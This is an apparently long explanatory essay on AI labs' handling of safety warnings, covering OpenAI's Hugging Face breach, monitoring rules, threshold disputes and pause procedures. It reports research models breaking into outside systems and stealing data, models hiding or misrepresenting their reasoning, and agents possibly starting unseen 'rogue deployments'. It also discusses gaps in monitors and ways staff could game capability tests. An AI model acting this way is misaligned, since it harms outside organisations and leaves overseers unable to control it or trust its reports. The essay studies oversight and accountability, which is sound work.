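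Legal investigations may reveal more. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked the company to preserve its documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Messages from late May could show what the team wrote, when, and to whom. European law may help less because its duty to report serious incidents applies to models on the market, and the main model in this case was only for internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

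OpenAI's lapse is probably not unique. Axios reports that in the weeks after the incident, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's most concrete reform is the 30-minute rule it adopted in August 2026, under which it expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show that a severe alert is false. Automated monitors raise the alerts by checking a model's actions and written reasoning for signs of unauthorized access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something worrying, and severe alerts page them at any hour.

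On June 27, staff judged that the activity was not dangerous enough to stop the test. Under the new rule, they would instead have had to decide whether the alert was false. Models really were misbehaving, so staff would have had to pause the test even if they thought the behavior was harmless. The NRC's staff faced a similar pair of questions when they voted on whether to shut down Davis-Besse and then on whether an accident was likely.

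This holds only if the system classifies the alert as severe. The June 27 alert came from an ordinary security tool, and OpenAI has not said how the new system would have classified it. A company could keep the rule but weaken it by classifying fewer alerts as severe. The rule also depends on people answering their pagers. In August, OpenAI was still working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responded.

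Thirty minutes may also be too long. An alert could take half an hour to arrive and the teams could take another half hour, so a model might continue for an hour after a monitor first detected a problem. On July 11, the models obtained confidential data from Hugging Face only 86 minutes after preparing their first successful intrusion. OpenAI has since added faster controls. Under measures it published on November 18, monitoring automatically stops the work if a model in training reaches the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the instruction, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

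OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at detecting this kind of behavior, so they may do worse on behavior that nobody has seen before. An earlier alert would also not have been enough by itself, because staff received one on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, and let the test continue. The default to pause is therefore probably more important than the better monitors.

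OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on which behavior staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a test. It explains that model misbehavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which may be why there was no obvious way to escalate the May observation.

OpenAI had a better process for handling findings about a model's abilities. In August it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it announced this the next day. For that decision it had a test, a written threshold and an advisory group responsible for judging the result. The team in May had seen misconduct, and OpenAI had no comparable test, threshold or group for that.

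### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Even a finding with a clear route to decision-makers can fail to change a decision if people disagree about what the framework requires. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the model's safety report that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached this level and was applying the related safeguards as a precaution.

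The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety commitments, objected that some safeguards were missing. It argued that a High rating in cybersecurity also required protections against the model itself misbehaving, for example by acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was "ambiguous," and that the framework required those protections only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex.

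OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. OpenAI was unsure about both the model's hacking ability and its autonomy, but it assumed that the model was dangerous at hacking and that it could not work independently for long periods. The ambiguity of OpenAI's own framework allowed it to treat the two doubts differently.

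The timing also counts against OpenAI. It published its interpretation in the safety report that accompanied the release, when the question already affected a finished product. As the Midas Project pointed out, the company could have clarified the wording months earlier. But OpenAI may have meant what it said, and protections against long-term scheming matter less for a model that can't work alone for long.

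The warning in this case came from outside OpenAI but was based on a finding made inside it. The finding passed the first four steps but lost some of its force at the fifth, because OpenAI applied fewer safeguards than its critics thought it had promised. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no authority has publicly decided whether the critics were right.

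The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the case as part of a pattern in which companies' commitments tend to give way when they conflict with a release. However, the group collects violations, so its list leaves out the commitments that held. A list of disasters that followed ignored warnings is selective in the same way.

### The dispute over "Critical"

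The argument resumed after the Hugging Face incident, with more at stake. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, quoted several critics who believed that the models involved had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. A model meets that threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

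Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the main model looked "awfully like" one that met the definition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed but acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute. For example, the flaws the models exploited might not have included the most severe kind. He also noted that the main model had worked independently for days, so OpenAI could no longer use the argument it had made in February.

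OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the threshold, but said it was conducting a thorough review. On July 28 OpenAI (2026) added that it would take the results to its safety committees under the framework. In August it wrote that it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the incident, as High. In September it called Astra, which was not involved, its first Critical model. This implies that OpenAI had not rated the main model in the incident Critical, but it did not explain why in the announcement.

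OpenAI gave the critics some support when it wrote in the technical report that the incident had shown AI agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments." That comes close to the second part of its definition of Critical. But hundreds of agents took part, with unusually large amounts of computing power, and they used passwords and access keys that people had accidentally left public. OpenAI could reasonably argue that this differs from one model planning an attack on its own.

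The rating made little practical difference to the main model, since OpenAI locked it away and stopped training it, but it matters more for the next disputed case. If a company can stop a model without deciding whether it crossed a threshold, outsiders learn little about where the threshold is, and the company can interpret the threshold differently when stopping would be more expensive.

### Anthropic's decision under doubt

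Anthropic had faced a similar uncertainty in May 2025, before releasing Claude Opus 4. The company had not determined that the model had crossed its threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. But Opus 4 had done clearly better than the previous model in key tests, so Anthropic could not rule out that the new model needed stronger protection. It released Opus 4 with its stricter safeguards, called ASL-3.

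The evaluators' doubt passed all five steps, partly because of how the policy was worded. The version in force at the time required Anthropic to apply the stricter safeguards if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. To avoid applying them, Anthropic therefore had to show that the model was safe. If the policy had required the safeguards only if there was proof that Opus 4 could help someone build a weapon, the same results would not have triggered them.

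Preparation helped too. A few months earlier, Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the safeguards, but it expected that a later one might, so it began preparing them. By May it had filters that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous weapons information, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and more than 100 security measures against theft of the model. When the doubtful results came, the company did not have to choose between a long delay and an unprotected release.

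That also makes the case a fairly easy test. The filters added only moderate computing costs, and Anthropic still released its model. The company has shown that it will take precautions it isn't sure are needed when they are affordable and already built. Its actions in May 2025 don't show whether it would have held Opus 4 back if the safeguards had not been ready.

Another limit of the approach is that no test can completely rule out a dangerous ability, so a company that acts on any doubt would soon apply the safeguards to every model. That may be acceptable for filters that inconvenience a few biologists, but it would be hard to sustain for a response as expensive as a halt. Anthropic reduced this problem by saying that it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

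### Staff fears about unreleased models

The most recent warnings were reported on November 24, 2026. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had proved difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely, while others thought researchers could solve the problems.

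An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe," that the company might slow down even when this was costly, and that it had already delayed a recent model's training to improve security. Neither response, as Mills reported it, addressed the claim that some models were too dangerous ever to release.

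Nobody outside the companies can yet tell whether the warning is accurate. The article mostly paraphrases its sources, and "many employees" could be a small minority or most of the research staff. The sources are anonymous, so readers can't tell how many had tested the models themselves. Worried people are also more likely to speak to a reporter than people who are not worried. The harm is described only broadly. One researcher told Mills that models much smarter than people would be able to "trick us successfully," a prediction about future models with no probability or date.

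There are also reasons to take the warning seriously. The sources, who work at two competing companies or know the debates there, describe the same problem. The Hugging Face incident showed that an unreleased model can do serious damage. Senior people have said similar things publicly, including Anthropic's head of alignment research, who wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company "to keep safe." Staff and leaders may therefore agree on much of the danger, which would mean that the people who can act have already heard the warning and at least partly believe it.

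The employees doubt the fourth step. They told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and some thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Anthropic's recent delay is some evidence against this, although six weeks is much less than the most worried employees want. If the companies hold the models back and nothing goes wrong, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the fears were justified. Internal documents could help if staff recorded what they expected a particular model to do, how likely they thought it was, and what would show they were wrong.

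## Building a binding route for capability warnings

A developer can ease the fears employees described to Mills by deciding, before anyone tests a model, how to respond to a worrying result and who can change that response.

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 100 tasks, each part of a serious cyberattack. It has set its capability threshold at 50 percent of such tasks, and the model solves 46. The developer prepared for results like this in eight steps.

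| Step | The developer's rule | How failure would show in the records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the threshold | Half of the tasks in a defined class | Someone rewrites the definition after a score arrives |
| 2. Set a margin below it | Act on a score of 41 or more out of 100 | Scores bunch just below 41 |
| 3. Name who reports | The head of testing, within a day | The report comes days after the test, or gives a different number from the test log |
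| 4. Set a deadline | A decision within three days of the report | Decisions carry later dates, or meetings end with a request for more analysis |
| 5. Fix the default | Without a decision, work on the model stops | Computer logs show the model running after the deadline |
| 6. Limit overrides | Two signatures, valid for 14 days | Overrides outnumber pauses, or repeat the same wording |
| 7. Inform outsiders | A government body and an outside evaluator within a day of the report, the public within 30 days | Outsiders learn of the result from the press |
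| 8. Set conditions for restarting | A larger test rules out 50 percent, or new safeguards pass a test | The conditions carry a later date than the pause |

The last column is mostly dates, counts and wording, so someone can check it without understanding the model. Internal auditors could do this, as long as they report to the board and not to the managers whose work they check.

### The threshold and the margin

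A threshold can be a description of harm, such as "significantly helps a novice," or a test score. The description covers what people care about, but staff who want to release the model can argue that it doesn't apply. A score is harder to dispute but is only as good as the tasks used to measure it. The developer can use both by describing the harm and asking experts with no part in the launch which tasks would show it and how many the model must complete. Any number they choose will be partly arbitrary, as the NRC's December 31 deadline was, but without one the developer can always find a reason to carry on.

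The 100 tasks are only a sample. The important figure is the true rate, the share of all such tasks that the model could solve. A score of 46 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 37 to 56 percent, so the true rate could easily be on either side of the threshold.

If the rule requires proof of danger, work continues, because the interval extends well below 50 percent. The model would have to solve at least 60 tasks before anyone had to act. If the rule requires the developer to rule danger out, work stops, because the interval includes 50 percent. Work would continue only if the model solved 40 or fewer. The two rules give opposite answers for every score from 41 to 59.

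A model with a true rate of 55 percent would score 60 or more only about 18 percent of the time, so the rule that requires proof of danger would miss it about four times in five. The other rule would wrongly stop a model with a true rate of 45 percent, also about four times in five.

The developer's line at 41 follows the stricter rule and leaves a margin of about ten points. A larger test would allow a smaller margin. With 600 tasks instead of 100, a score of 45 percent would rule out a true rate of 50. The margin should be wider if the model is still learning. If its true rate could rise by five points before the next test, the developer should act on any score above 35.

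### What a wrong pause costs

Managers will correctly object that the model is probably below the threshold. If every true rate seemed equally likely before the test, a score of 46 leaves only about a 21 percent chance that the true rate is above 50.

The expected-loss rule shows whether that is enough to act on. Suppose each day of delay costs $5 million, and a model above the threshold has a 2 percent chance of causing $50 billion of harm with ordinary safeguards, an expected loss of $1 billion. Stronger safeguards would prevent 80 percent of that loss but take six weeks to build. The developer could also pause for two weeks to run 500 new tasks, and extend the pause only if the model is found to be above the threshold.

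| Choice | Expected cost of delay | Expected harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | $0 | $210 million | $210 million |
| Pause for six weeks and add safeguards | $210 million | $42 million | $252 million |
| Pause for two weeks and run a larger test | $99 million | $42 million | $141 million |

About four times in five, the developer will spend $70 million on a two-week pause that turns out to have been unnecessary. The pause is still the cheapest choice, assuming that the larger test gives a clear answer. Nobody can know that the chance of harm is 2 percent, but pausing is cheaper than continuing whenever that chance is above about 1.2 percent.

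If the model then solves 225 of the 500 new tasks, its total is 271 out of 600. The interval is about 41 to 49 percent, which is below 50 percent, so work restarts. If it solves 245, the interval still includes 50 percent and the pause continues. Counting the first 100 tasks makes the test slightly more cautious, because a score that triggers a pause tends to be inflated by chance.

### From a score to a decision

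The head of testing may work for the executive in charge of the launch, and so have a reason to soften a worrying score. The developer therefore has the testing system send every score automatically and immediately to a fixed list of people, including a board member. Nobody can then soften a score before it reaches them, the way Nokia's managers softened news of delays. Because a number without an explanation is easy to dismiss, the head of testing follows up within a day with the uncertainty interval, a personal estimate of the probability that the model is above the threshold, and any faults in the test.

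Tests cover only the dangers somebody thought to test for. The OpenAI team that saw models passing messages in May 2026 had no test score to report. The developer therefore lets any employee start the same three-day clock by stating a specific harm, a rough probability and the decision that should change. This will produce more false alarms, but a named person has to answer each one.

The three-day deadline is a compromise. OpenAI's 30-minute rule suits a model that is misbehaving at that moment, but staff need longer to check a test score for errors. A deadline such as "when the analysis is complete" could be postponed indefinitely.

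If work stops by default, people who want to continue can't do so just by postponing the meeting, so they have a reason to hold it. The drawback is that work will sometimes stop because someone is on vacation, so everyone with a part in the decision needs a deputy.

The developer also has to define what stops. Its default stops public release, further training of the model, and all internal use except safety tests, while work on other models continues. This costs more than holding back only the release, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without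 human knowledge.

### Overrides, disclosure and restarting

The developer requires two signatures to override a trigger, one of them from a person whose pay does not depend on the launch. Banning overrides would be simpler, but a test will eventually turn out to be faulty, and once the company has broken its own rule, breaking it again will be easier. Letting the chief executive override alone would be faster, but the trigger would then offer no protection against the chief executive's own misjudgment.

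Both signers write down their estimate of the probability that the model is above the threshold. If they write 5 percent every time, and larger tests later place a third of those models above the threshold, auditors can show that the estimates were too low.

Publishing a score immediately would let outsiders object in time, but it would also reveal to attackers and rivals what the model can do. A confidential notice avoids that problem, provided that the terms of access let recipients speak out if the company ignores its own rule. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed Anthropic's work on behalf of METR under terms that let the company veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, METR kept its conclusions, and the reviewers expect different terms in future. But if Anthropic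 had used its veto, readers might never have known that the review existed.

A pause with a set end date is easy to plan for, but it may end before anyone has fixed the problem. A pause that ends when managers feel satisfied will probably end when the pressure to launch is greatest. The developer therefore sets the pass mark for its safeguards before it needs those safeguards. OpenAI had not done so when Astra reached the Critical level.

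### Who should hold the right to stop

The safety team understands the evidence best and can act within hours. Its members don't bear the losses from a delay, so they may sometimes stop work too readily. They may also stop it too rarely, because the chief executive controls their budget and careers. The chief executive can weigh the danger against the company's other needs, but answers to investors for the launch and would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

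A board committee has more distance from the launch, but it meets only occasionally and depends on what managers tell it, which was a problem at Silicon Valley Bank. An outside body can best represent the people who would be harmed, though it knows the least about the model and would usually be the slowest to act.

The developer can split the right to stop work between the safety team and the board committee. The safety team can order a two-week stop alone, because a short stop does little harm compared with a disaster. The committee must agree to any extension and provide one of the two signatures on any override. It reviews each stop on the evidence the team had at the time, because no one should be punished for a well-supported stop that proves unnecessary.

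The company could still ignore its own rules, so an outside body needs the power to enforce them. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds to Amodei's comparison of METR's monitoring with bank supervision by arguing that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. Penalties may not be enough, since American bank regulators often waited when the law gave them a choice. An outside body with the power to stop work would therefore also need its own trigger and deadline for acting.

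### Independent investigation of serious incidents

Some incidents will happen despite the procedure, and a company that investigates itself has reasons to end the inquiry early. On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI said its models had broken into Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for outside investigations.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that companies log cases in which models acted against people's intentions, and that independent researchers lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 cases at major developers. The investigators would establish which models took part, what safeguards were running, and whether the models had deceived people or worked together. They would also look for the cause, such as training runs that rewarded the behavior, and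 judge whether the company's planned fix would remove it.

To do this, they would have to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggests that investigators could publish basic facts sooner by doing a narrower one.

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident was much smaller. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and had agreed to answer seven questions. OpenAI could redact their account, but they said it cut nothing important to their conclusions. beSpacific's repost of METR's account (2026) adds that the investigation did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process.

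A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* praised the researchers but blamed OpenAI for the restrictions. The commenter called for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes, and suggested a law requiring companies to cooperate when an incident passes a set level of severity. That trigger would be easier to write than a capability threshold, because people can usually agree on what an incident damaged.

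### Noisy tests and gaming

When a test is noisy, a strict rule can cause long delays. Suppose the developer tests a model ten times during training, and its true rate is 35 percent throughout. Each test has about one chance in eight of producing a score of 41 or more, so the chance of at least one false alarm is nearly three in four. If every alarm caused a six-week delay, managers would soon press for a higher threshold. Under the developer's rule, a false alarm causes a delay of two weeks at most, and a model like this would almost never fail the larger test. The developer could also write the 500 extra tasks in advance and finish the larger test in a few days.

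*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) raises a more basic objection to making companies argue that a model is safe. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make that case convincingly for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments, and they might approve dangerous models under commercial pressure. Westover adds that waiting for a model to become dangerous before stopping is like waiting to brake until the car is near a cliff.

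This objection is strongest against rules that require a judgment of a model's overall safety. A larger test can usually settle the narrower question of whether a model can solve half of a set of tasks. But a low score shows only that the model lacks that one ability, and the margin gives developers only a little more time to stop. Westover would prefer limits that need no such judgment, such as barring companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research.

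Strict rules also invite gaming. Staff could give the model fewer attempts, write poor instructions for it, or drop tasks it does well on as "unrealistic." Each choice might look reasonable on its own. Outsiders could make this harder by writing some of the tasks and keeping them from the people who train the model. The developer could also set in advance how much effort testers must put into getting the model's best performance. Auditors should also compare scores across models. If five models in a row score between 37 and 40, and none scores between 41 and 44, the auditors should find out why.

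### When only one company pauses

Even a well-judged pause may let a competitor take the lead. Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that halting AI progress and resuming later in a worse position looks like a blunder. Amodei also rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

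A short pause gives competitors less of an advantage, though Amodei calls even Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The invented developer's first pause is a third as long. Anthropic used its delay to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

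A slowdown across the United States might shrink its lead over China less than it seems. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that it would slow Chinese companies too, because they train on the output of American models and could steal American methods. The lead could still shrink, since Chinese companies also make progress of their own.

If the leading companies paused together, none would lose ground to the others. But American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a court might see a joint pause as such an agreement. According to *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026), the companies had asked for legal protection, and by September Congress already had a bill to provide it. Critics suspected another motive. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) highlights the line "Stop pretending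 antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel."

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, told Amodei to "go ahead" without anyone else's permission. He is right that a company can pause alone, but doing so puts it at a disadvantage. A joint pause would remove that disadvantage, and so would a law that applied to every developer, without requiring them to reach an agreement.

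### Amodei's proposals and the replies

Amodei outlined such a law on November 30, 2026. Lifland (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

- Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, would test the models.
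- Evaluators working inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees, and would check that its safety controls work as described.
- The government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.
- An agency could lengthen the initial 60-to-90-day wait before a company uses a much stronger model to improve future ones.

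The first three would mostly produce information, while the power to block would make a warning binding. But the phrase "unacceptable risk" leaves unclear who has the burden of proof, and an agency that demanded proof of danger might hesitate as the NRC did over Davis-Besse. Lifland expects disputes over such judgments but would still rather have the government decide than trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. The same day, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, came closer to settling who has the burden by proposing that developers prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

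Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many firms that make small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). He had made a similar complaint in October about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier model, and Sacks said it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

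Sacks has a point about fixed limits, because computing gets cheaper and more companies will pass any given limit every year. Lawmakers could raise the limit regularly or exempt models well behind the most capable ones, though safety advocates reply that small models anyone can download and modify also carry risks. The charge about Anthropic's motives is weaker. A company that wanted rules mainly to protect itself would probably also ask for protection from lawsuits and stricter state laws. Amodei opposes both. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him saying that complying with the law should not shield a company from liability, and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

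Other critics think the proposals do too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's own 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped in September to gain an extra year or two. The effect is small because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock use a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland, who works there, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both sets of estimates rely on the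 project's modeling, so they are not independent, and Lifland stresses that his are highly uncertain.

Congress had passed no such law by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but nobody can enforce it. Anthropic's 14-day wait is also voluntary. The wait would still leave enough time for a test like the hypothetical developer's 500 extra tasks before the new model began to speed up research on the next one.
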